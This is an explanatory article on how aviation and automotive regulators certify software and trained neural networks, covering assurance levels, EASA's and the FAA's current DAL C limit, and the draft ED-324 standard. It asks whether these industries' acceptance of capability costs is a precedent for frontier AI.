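# Machine learning certification in aviation and cars as a precedent for accepting capability costs

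## How aircraft and car software is approved, and what counts as a capability cost

Machine learning certification means showing that a function built from a trained model is safe enough to use in an aeroplane or a car. Aviation and the car industry built their safety rules around conventional software, which programmers write to meet stated requirements. With a trained model, usually a neural network, engineers instead choose examples and a training procedure, which sets the numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour. Both industries are now working out what to require of these models.

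The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. Both were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described them to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors. The agency's one condition was that bringing in AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

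The two industries also interest people who work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) because they look like a precedent. If aircraft and car makers do leave better-performing technology unused until someone can vouch for it, governments might reasonably ask AI developers to do the same. Whether aircraft and car makers do this depends on how approval works and what they give up to get it.

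### Severity, probability and the assurance level

To get a large aeroplane approved, engineers first consider what would happen if each of its functions, such as flight control or fuel management, stopped, worked incorrectly or activated when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that losing a function is often the least serious of these failures. For example, pilots can fly the aircraft themselves if the autopilot disconnects, but they may have to fight its commands if it steers wrongly.

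Each bad outcome, or "failure condition", goes into a severity class. The classes and figures below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on large aeroplanes. The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL) that normally goes with each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
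|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

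The regulation itself sets the limit in words rather than numbers. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to happen during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that single failures will happen.

The guidance printed with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European rules for large aeroplanes, explains the figure of 10⁻⁹. Historically, operational and airframe causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aeroplane's systems. New designs should therefore have no more than 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour from systems. Checking that total requires analysing all the aeroplane's systems together, so the drafters assumed, "arbitrarily" by their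 own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Rushby derives the same number in a second way. A hundred aeroplanes flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aeroplane has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, the probability of each of these hundred possible failures must stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour if none is to occur in the life of the fleet. Modern fleets fly far more hours than that, but the figure has not changed. Regulators use it as an aid to judgement. The FAA says a design that meets the numbers offers "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

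For physical parts, engineers can multiply failure probabilities. If a hidden fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being present, the second failure needed to cause a disaster can be allowed to occur at about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives a combined rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so adding a second identical computer does not protect against them.

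A complex system has too many states for anyone to test them all, so the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work must be, and the development assurance level (DAL) expresses this rigour. EASA lets applicants take credit for independence between parts of a system when they assign levels, which can reduce the rigour required.

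### What DO-178C asks of conventional software

The standard DO-178C turns an assurance level into a list of tasks. The US standards body RTCA issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". EASA's counterpart guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also allows alternatives, provided they keep software just as safe.

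For a function that pumps fuel between tanks to keep an aeroplane balanced, the developer first writes high-level requirements, such as starting the pump when one side holds a given amount more fuel than the other. The developer then refines these into low-level requirements precise enough to program from, and writes the code. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. The tests also come from the requirements, and cover both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range.

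The developer then measures structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests exercised. A part that no test reached indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Level A adds a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage. If the pump starts only when the tanks are out of balance, the pump is healthy and the crew has not overridden it, the tests must show that each of those conditions can change the outcome by itself. Rushby observes that this criterion forces detailed requirements as well as thorough testing, because requirements-based tests can meet it only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

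The work required rises with the level, though less steeply than the probability targets. In DO-178B, the 1992 edition that DO-178C updated, Rushby counts 28 objectives at Level D, 57 at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. Level E has no objectives. People outside the development team are responsible for some of the objectives. A neural network fits this scheme badly because its behaviour depends on parameters that no one wrote to meet a particular requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined this mismatch for the industry's standards as a whole.

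### Proof, process and measured failure rates

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three things in this field, and they differ a good deal in strength.

One is a mathematical proof that a program's behaviour has a stated property for every input the proof's assumptions allow. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers such formal methods. Rushby explains that a developer gets credit for a formal analysis only if the method is sound, meaning that it may raise false alarms but will not miss an error. Even then, the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. By Rushby's account, essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors, and proving that the code met those requirements would not have prevented the failures.

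A failure rate can also be measured by running the system for a long time and counting failures. This works for modest targets, but it is not feasible to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before entry into service, since a thousand aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. DO-178C does cover software reliability models and service history, but the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows both under "Alternative Methods", separate from the main objectives.

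Aviation software approval rests mainly on confidence from a disciplined process. The stated purpose of DO-178C is software that does its job "with a level of confidence in safety" that meets airworthiness requirements. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the argument that connects the standard's objectives to that purpose. They had to reconstruct much of it because the text left it implicit, and they reported that it is difficult to discern why a given piece of evidence supports a given conclusion.

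Rushby calls the result a conundrum. The targets are failure rates, the evidence concerns correctness, and the higher levels just ask for more of it. Rushby's way across, which builds on earlier work by Littlewood and others, is to treat assurance as raising the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, which leaves:

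P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

For nuclear protection systems, the first factor is taken as 1, and random testing is used to push the second below about 10⁻³. In aviation, the second factor is in effect taken as 1, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would imply about a one-in-a-billion chance that Level A software is imperfect. Rushby doubts that the chance is this low. Incidents suggest that recent software fails at around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and extensive testing of complete aircraft may supply a factor of 10⁻³ for which developers claim no credit. That would leave only about 10⁻⁴ for the DO-178B process. These values are plausible rather than measured, but they suggest that DO-178B probably falls several orders of magnitude short of the formal target.

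The safety record is still very good. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had software error as its accepted cause. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, complicate that statement but support the point about requirements. The flight-control function involved worked as specified, using false readings from a single sensor, and Boeing had rated its unwanted activation below catastrophic because it expected pilots to counter it in time. Congress responded in 2020 by instructing that applicants clearly document failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA included this in the 2024 guidance. In the same month as that guidance, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule, standardised the assessment criteria across the systems of large aeroplanes, including flight controls.

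### Who has to agree before a sale

An aircraft maker needs approval before a new type enters service. The maker and the aviation authority first settle which rules apply, adding special conditions where needed, and the maker then proposes how to show compliance. According to Rushby, the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software on its own, because it has learned from experience that many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Much of the day-to-day checking is done by engineers whom the FAA approves but the companies employ. Rushby partly defends this arrangement, although it looks questionable, because company engineers know their systems better and there are more of them.

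The European Union uses type approval for cars, which means an authority approves the design of a vehicle or piece of equipment before it is sold. A technical service tests a representative vehicle, a national authority grants the approval, and the maker may then sell that type throughout the Union.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and starts selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls, but only after sales begin. A feature that no federal standard covers needs no federal permission. Makers on both continents also follow voluntary engineering standards, of which ISO 26262 is the best known. So a company with a capable but poorly understood driving function may have to wait in Europe, while in the United States it can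 sell the function and risk a recall or a lawsuit.

Makers can also make a system's safety easier to show by limiting the conditions in which it operates. Suppose a company builds a system that drives a car in motorway traffic, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 km/h. The conditions a system is designed to work in are called its operational design domain (ODD). The company has to show that the system is safe within its ODD, and that it hands back control or stops safely when rain starts. It doesn't have to show that the system is safe on city streets at night, because the system will not operate there.

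### Capability cost, and a test for it

Capability cost is performance given up to obtain assurance. One form is a narrower range of use. The 60 km/h motorway system is an example if the same technology could have driven faster or in rain and the company held it back for lack of evidence. A maker may also leave out a function, such as a camera-based landing aid whose neural network nobody can show to be reliable enough. It may accept lower accuracy by using a small model that engineers can analyse instead of a larger one that scores better. Or it may keep the full function and spend more money and time on a second sensor, an independent monitor or another year of testing. Rushby judges that DO-178B eliminates coding defects, "but it does so at great cost".

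These costs fall on different people. A supplier pays for additional testing and may pass the bill to an airline, while a driver goes without automated steering in the rain. The costs also differ as evidence of what an industry will tolerate, because customers lose no capability when a firm spends more to ship the same function. Some of the performance given up would also have improved safety. Enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which only software makes possible, have largely ended accidents in which crews fly a sound aeroplane into terrain. Rushby notes that such accidents used to account for half of all aviation deaths. If assurance requirements had been strict enough to keep those systems out, more people would have died.

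An episode counts as an industry accepting a capability cost if it meets three conditions: a more capable design was available, the maker or the regulator rejected it because there was too little assurance that it was safe, and the rejection held even when competitors could use such a design.

Availability is the condition that people most easily overlook. For a case to count, somebody must have built a better design for the task in question, or come close enough to measure it. Suppose that every airliner in 1995 flew on hand-written control laws, and that no neural network of the time could have flown one better. The makers would then have given up nothing. They might have been willing to accept a capability cost, but their record would look the same whether they valued assurance above performance or merely used the best tool they had.

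The reason for the refusal also needs checking, because companies turn down capable designs over weight, price, weak demand or habit. Habit is strong in aviation, where Rushby says new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart. The best evidence of the reason is a rule that excludes the design for lack of assurance, or a developer's own account of why it chose the weaker option.

The condition about competitors distinguishes firms that show restraint from those that merely lack temptation. A US car maker that holds back an unproven function while a rival sells a similar one loses customers. Makers of large aeroplanes rarely face that choice, because the American and European rules are largely harmonised and bind every firm that wants to sell in either market. Their refusals meet the condition only where they could have avoided those rules through a laxer regulator or a less regulated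 product. In other cases, the refusals are good evidence that a shared rule can maintain restraint, but poor evidence of what a firm would do without one.

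## Where trained networks are allowed on aircraft, and why the limit sits there

Europe's aviation regulator and the industry's draft standard both cover trained networks only up to DAL C for now. A company can seek approval for a network whose failure would noticeably reduce safety margins, but not yet for one whose failure could overwhelm the crew or destroy the aeroplane. The FAA decides case by case and has also begun with functions whose failure would do little harm. The reason for these positions is that the usual software checks reveal little about a network, and flight testing can make up for that only at the lower assurance levels.

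### Why the usual checks reveal so little

A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights. In a network that looks for other aircraft in a camera image, each artificial neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The final numbers indicate whether there is an aircraft in the picture, and where. The program that does this arithmetic is short and conventional, and a developer can trace and test it under DO-178C. But the weights, which come from training, determine how well the network spots aircraft.

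A reviewer can find the line of code that starts the fuel pump described earlier and the requirement that justifies it, but nobody can trace a network's weight to a requirement in this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits how far they can link requirements to the implementation. The paper is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Detailed requirements are also hard to write. An engineer can require a network to detect a light aircraft at a certain distance, but cannot easily break "looks like an aircraft" down into steps precise enough to program from, which is often why the developer chose a network.

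Structural coverage, which shows what the tests missed in conventional code, fails in a different way. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore produce 100% coverage. A developer could get that score with a single photograph of an empty sky and have no evidence that the network can recognise an aircraft.

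A frozen model should give the same answer every time it processes the same image on the same computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues are therefore right, for frozen models, that the outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", although the web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee writing the new standard, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The remaining uncertainty is about how the network will respond to images that nobody has tried. Conventional programs can surprise their developers too, but an engineer can read the code to see how it will handle an untested case. With a network, the engineer has to infer this from its performance on a sample, and the inference is reliable only to the extent that the sample resembles what the aircraft will encounter in service.

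Developers train networks on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert them to run on much smaller equipment on board. The conversion can slightly change a network's behaviour, so the developer has to check the installed version as well as the original.

### How far flight hours can go

If engineers cannot read a network's behaviour from its weights, they could try to measure its failure rate instead. Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined this approach for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

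Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

The table applies this to the probability limits that normally go with each assurance level.

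| DAL | Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aeroplane flying without a break | 100 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

These figures are the best case for the developer, because they assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the requirement at DAL A from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the developer retrains the network to fix the fault, the weights change, and the hours flown with the old weights no longer count directly as evidence about the new ones.

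Simulation can produce test hours much faster than flying can, but the result then depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the world. A claim of one failure in a billion hours would need extraordinary confidence in the simulator. Counting each of the many pictures a camera takes per second as a separate test does not help much either, because successive pictures of the same scene are nearly identical.

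Butler and Finelli also considered writing several versions of a program separately and having them vote. This would give a very low failure rate if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not establish that independence at the rates in question. Models that extrapolate from the faults found and fixed during development also required excessive testing.

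The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, so it cannot be the whole reason for keeping networks out of DAL A. Nobody has flown three billion hours to qualify a conventional flight-control program, because regulators approve such programs on the strength of their development process. A network developer lacks much of the evidence that process provides, and at DAL A and B cannot replace it with measurement. Measurement starts to become practical at DAL C, as 300,000 hours is about a year's flying for a moderately large fleet. DAL C is therefore a reasonable place for a boundary, but the regulators have not said that they derived it this way, and they give different reasons.

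### The limit at DAL C

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing the draft standard, which is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, the first issue would cover models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use, up to DAL C. Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs in which somebody has marked every aircraft.

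This scope excludes models that keep learning in flight. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If the hazard assessment gives a function a level higher than C, the developer cannot use the standard. The committee describes this limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee, which includes regulators and works by consensus, has not agreed on initial guidance for DAL A or B. So the limit partly reflects what the members could agree on.

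EASA set a similar limit in the second issue of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024. The agency will "initially" accept only applications whose machine learning constituent contains no items (individual pieces of software or hardware) at DAL A or B. EASA's reasons are that there is still little operational experience with the guidance and no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the more challenging objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from unlabelled data, EASA accepts nothing above DAL D because some of the methods are even less mature.

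The Concept Paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA already applies it to certification projects through special conditions. The agency intends to revisit the limits as experience grows, but nobody can gain operational experience with networks at DAL B while they are not allowed there. Experience at DAL C and D will help, though it will mostly concern functions where occasional errors are tolerable.

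EASA's guidance also prevents designers from getting around the limit by taking credit for independence between parts, as they can in conventional systems. The designer of a DAL B function cannot surround the network with ordinary checking software and then argue that the network itself needs only DAL C, because EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine learning constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly write that a network gets no credit simply for being a small part of a larger system.

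The two documents differ on ground systems for air traffic control, which have their own assurance scales. The 2025 draft extends to software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3, both of which EASA's 2024 paper excludes. Lower numbers are more demanding on these scales, unlike on EASA's scale of AI authority. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore follow the draft in full and still be outside what EASA said it would accept.

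### How much authority the system has

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they decide and do on their own. Its paper for the September 2026 directors' conference uses a scale from 0 to 3. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information but does not interact directly with a user and has no link to a decision.

A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries out every action. EASA divides Level 1 into 1A, where the system adds to what the person can perceive, and 1B, where it helps the person choose what to do. The traffic detector described above is a Level 1 system if it only shows the pilot where the other aircraft is.

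At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, while the person oversees all of them and can override any. EASA calls Level 2A cooperation and Level 2B collaboration. At Level 3 the system has full authority. A person oversees it remotely at Level 3A, and no user is involved at Level 3B. EASA regards accountability as unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, but expects Level 3 to need special treatment because authority has passed to the machine.

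These levels are separate from the DAL, which depends on what happens when the function fails. A network that adjusted the cabin temperature with nobody supervising it would have Level 3 authority, but its failures might be minor. A network that only displayed information could need a high DAL if pilots relied on it when an error would be disastrous and they had no time to notice it.

The two scales influence each other, because a person who can correct an error may make its effect less severe. Designers can overestimate this benefit, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

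### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started later than EASA, which wrote general guidance before approving anything. The FAA prefers to learn from actual projects and generalise afterwards. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first".

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants should use the existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, meaning frozen models, from "learning" AI that changes in service, and the FAA will at first approve only learned AI. The FAA wants to begin with narrow, less critical functions, and it sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, and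 keeps responsibility with the people who design and develop the system.

When existing methods do not cover what an applicant proposes, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to settle and record how the applicant will show compliance. They have done this for a small DAL D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only a component, so the two agencies agree on this point.

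They disagree about what the evidence should describe. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes how developers build a model, when the evaluation should concentrate on the model that ends up in the aircraft. In meetings with industry, it has listed properties that it wants applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

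This request is notable because the FAA accepts DO-178C, where most of the objectives concern process. A good argument for it is that the industry has decades of experience with conventional software developed under such a process and almost none with networks developed under ED-324, so a record of careful work is weaker evidence for a network. Measurements of the installed model also bear directly on how often it will be wrong. But measurement can support only failure rates that someone has time to measure. The FAA's preference suits DAL C and D well, but at DAL A and B it would require the millions and billions of hours in the table.

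Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the agencies do not agree on a common process, companies will have to do the certification work twice, at a cost that would probably rule out machine learning. Their employers would benefit from a single process, so they have a reason to argue for one. Still, any function lost this way would be lost to poor coordination, so its absence would not show that the industry had chosen safety over performance.

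### What is changing

SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published ED-324, as far as EUROCAE's pages show. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At that time, the two organizations planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's (2026) annual report, issued in June, still listed the standard as under development. By late October, the EUROCAE page listed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including worked examples and a study of what reinforcement learning would require, is due in mid-2027.

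The delay matters to EASA because it wants the standard in time to support its own rules. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The EU's AI Act, a general law covering many industries, obliges EASA to bring certain requirements for trustworthy AI into aviation law, and EASA presents the proposal as its response. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. The proposal is only the general half of the scheme, and a second proposal will apply it to particular fields, such as aircraft design or air traffic management.

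In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge, and considers Level 3 systems for the first time. Neither addition by itself raises the DAL at which applicants may use a network. An applicant could be allowed to use a new training method, or to give a system more authority, and still be restricted to functions whose failure has limited consequences.

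Another part of the draft, a proposal called "net safety benefit", might affect the limit more. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, as mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes it, an applicant who showed that an AI system made operations safer overall could have the required assurance level lowered by one, if an EASA board agreed. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set minimum. If EASA adopts this, some functions that now need DAL B might qualify for DAL C, which would bring them within the range of the draft standard. EASA would also be admitting that keeping a useful system out of the cockpit can lead to deaths, as strict rules on ground proximity warnings might once have done.

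According to the same post, the draft covers large language models, under strict limits on criticality. EASA does not currently consider it possible to certify artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task.

### A study of a DAL A network

In July 2026 the FAA's technical centre published research on a function well above the current limit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that would keep an aircraft's nose lined up with the middle of the runway after touchdown. Most of its authors work for GE Aerospace, and it carries a notice that it does not represent FAA policy.

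In the design, cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate neural network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The paper considers two versions, one that a pilot can override (EASA's Level 2) and one with no pilot involved (Level 3B). It assigns DAL A to both, because a failure in either could be catastrophic.

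The hazard assessment shows why this function is much harder to assure than a warning display. It rates the loss of steering data from all three channels as catastrophic, just like wrong data. Each network has a filter that rejects images unlike those it was trained on. In an advisory system, that is a sensible precaution because the pilot can carry on without the advice. Here, the filter lets errors through if it rejects too few images, and may leave the aircraft without guidance at landing speed if it rejects too many. Three channels help if a camera breaks, but if all three ran the same network, they could all make the same mistake.

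The safety argument for such a system uses an approach called overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards. The developer has to show that the specified behaviour is what the users actually need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The researchers had earlier tried the method on a DAL D function and wanted a more demanding example.

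The network was far from ready for an aircraft. Its images came from a commercial flight simulator, X-Plane 11, and showed a single runway from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. Its developers reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that they could analyse the network with Marabou, a program that can prove properties of small neural networks. They trained the main version on about 179,000 images from all conditions. Its average squared error was 2.7 in overcast weather, between 3.2 and 3.7 in the morning and afternoon, and 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night.

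The builders shrank the pictures, discarding most of the visual detail, so that a tool could analyse the network. This is a small example of a capability cost, but the system is hypothetical, so nobody gave up a better version that was about to be installed. The authors chose the system from four candidates using a scoring scheme that gave ease of publication nine times the weight of safety criticality. The study offers a way to organise an argument for DAL A but not the evidence that the argument would need, and it leaves the existing limit in place.

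### The first product at the limit

The network closest to approval at DAL C is a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean. It analyses camera images to detect anything the aircraft might hit. The pilots' association AOPA describes PilotEye, the version for aeroplanes, as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems, used to detect birds, gliders and parachutes. Many such hazards carry no radio equipment to broadcast their position. In EASA's terms, the detector is a Level 1 system because it alerts the pilot but does not fly the aircraft.

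Daedalean's partner Avidyne, an American avionics maker, applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, according to *Behind the Scenes*, a company-written article in Future Transport News. EASA was to review the product at the same time. The expected approval date then kept moving. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave it as early 2025. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that the authorities had completed two of four planned audits and that approval should come by the end of the year. In October, AOPA said the product was still undergoing certification. EASA's AI programme manager later mentioned early 2026 as a possibility, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

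None of these accounts records an approval, and it is unclear whether either authority has since granted one. The last expected date was at least four years after the application. Assurance accounts for some of that time, since the company and the regulators had to work out what evidence to ask for while they were already gathering it. But new avionics from small companies are often late for other reasons too, and the published accounts do not separate the causes.

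### What the limit excludes, and whether anyone had it

The limit excludes trained networks from any role in which their failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, such as steering on the runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another American research report, lists autonomous flight control and collision avoidance as promising uses that nobody yet knows how to certify with confidence.

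The limit often restricts what people may do with a network's output more than it restricts the network itself. A traffic detector that shows the pilot a symbol can qualify at DAL C. If the same detector steered the aircraft away from traffic, a false alarm could cause an accident, so the function would probably need a higher level. Limiting the detector to showing a symbol leaves the steering to the pilot, which is a capability cost if the machine would have steered well enough.

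For most of these functions there is little sign that it would have. Daedalean had strong reasons to be optimistic about autonomous flight, yet Hughes reported in 2023 that the company did not expect to have a Level 3 system for electric air taxis ready for certification until 2028. Airbus announced in 2020 that an A350 flown by a test crew had taxied, taken off and landed automatically in a demonstration using image recognition. Airliners could already land automatically with conventional software at airports with suitable radio equipment, so the gain would have been automatic landing at other airports. The demonstration does not show how reliably the system would have done this in regular service.

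The best indication that assurance rules have changed what companies build is a 2024 statement by EASA. The agency wrote that learned systems still dominated the applications it received, but that aviation's high safety standards were pushing "certain applicants" towards systems based on explicitly stated knowledge. These companies seem to have turned away from machine learning because they could not provide enough assurance for it. EASA did not name them or say how well their learned alternatives had worked, so we don't know how much performance they gave up.

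## What an applicant must show about a trained network

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that give confidence in a model produced from data. These activities must provide the evidence that traceability and structural coverage cannot provide for a network. The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper lists objectives for each stage of the work and suggests ways to meet them. The applicant then proposes its own plan.

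Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests checking the product against them up the right. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because it goes through this descent and ascent twice. The applicant first sets requirements, prepares data, trains a model and verifies it on the training computer. The applicant then converts the model to run on aircraft equipment and verifies it again. The draft standard ED-324 uses the same shape, as Valot, Fabre and colleagues explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

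The W came out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, known as CoDANN. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The 2019–2020 project defined the process and studied how networks perform on new data, with a visual landing aid as its example. The 2020–2021 follow-up dealt with flight hardware and explainability, and used Daedalean's traffic detector. Daedalean therefore helped design a process that its own product would have to go through.

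### From a safety target to an accuracy requirement

The W starts with requirements for the machine learning constituent, which is the trained model together with the data processing it needs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the simple example of a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A forward-facing camera films the airport, and a neural network processes the images to detect the signs.

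The applicant has to define the constituent's operational design domain, including conditions such as weather, brightness and camera blur from vibration. EASA lets this domain be narrower than the range of conditions in which the whole system operates. If the network reads signs badly in fog, the applicant can exclude fog, and crews will then taxi in fog without its warnings. The guidance treats this loss of capability as an ordinary design option.

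The applicant also needs to state how accurate the network must be. Conventional software has a design assurance level (DAL) but no numerical failure target. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components and shows how to turn the failure target into an accuracy requirement.

The hazard assessment rates a missed warning as minor, because the pilots are looking for signs themselves. After dividing the permitted failures among their possible causes, the network and the logic behind it may miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi runs. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and the system must recognise a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves time for twelve pictures. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each picture with probability p, independently of the others, then:

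P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.00005. A network can therefore miss the sign in one picture out of ten and still meet the limit, because it gets twelve chances to detect the sign.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the network's misses are independent from one picture to the next. Under that assumption, a safety target a hundred times stricter would only halve the permitted miss rate, from about 0.12 to 0.06. But a network that misses a sign in one picture will often miss it in the next. Suppose a network reads nine signs out of ten perfectly and never recognises the tenth because its paint has faded. It misses one picture in ten, which is within the permitted rate, but the crew gets no warning at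 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges this, uses the formula only to set the requirement, and says the applicant must verify the system with realistic sequences. This is a sensible division, but it means most of the evidence must come from the later tests. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit of 2 in 10,000, an applicant would need about 15,000 independent taxi runs past a sign without one failure. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, so a network that reported a sign in every picture would meet the requirement. Pai plans to add them and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

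### Data the applicant can account for

The next stage produces three sets of examples. The developer fits the model to the training set, compares versions of it on the validation set, and keeps the test set for the final check. For safety-related functions, the test set must not share any examples with the other two. Ideally, EASA wants the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data filling gaps such as conditions at the edge of what the aircraft can do.

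The applicant has to record where the data came from and be able to repeat every change made to it. People or software label the pictures, and the applicant must check those labels against written requirements even if a contractor supplied them. EASA also asks applicants to look for errors caused by using a single source, or by using one camera for development and another in service. These rules discourage using large collections of pictures from the internet, because nobody can reconstruct where the pictures came from or how they were labelled.

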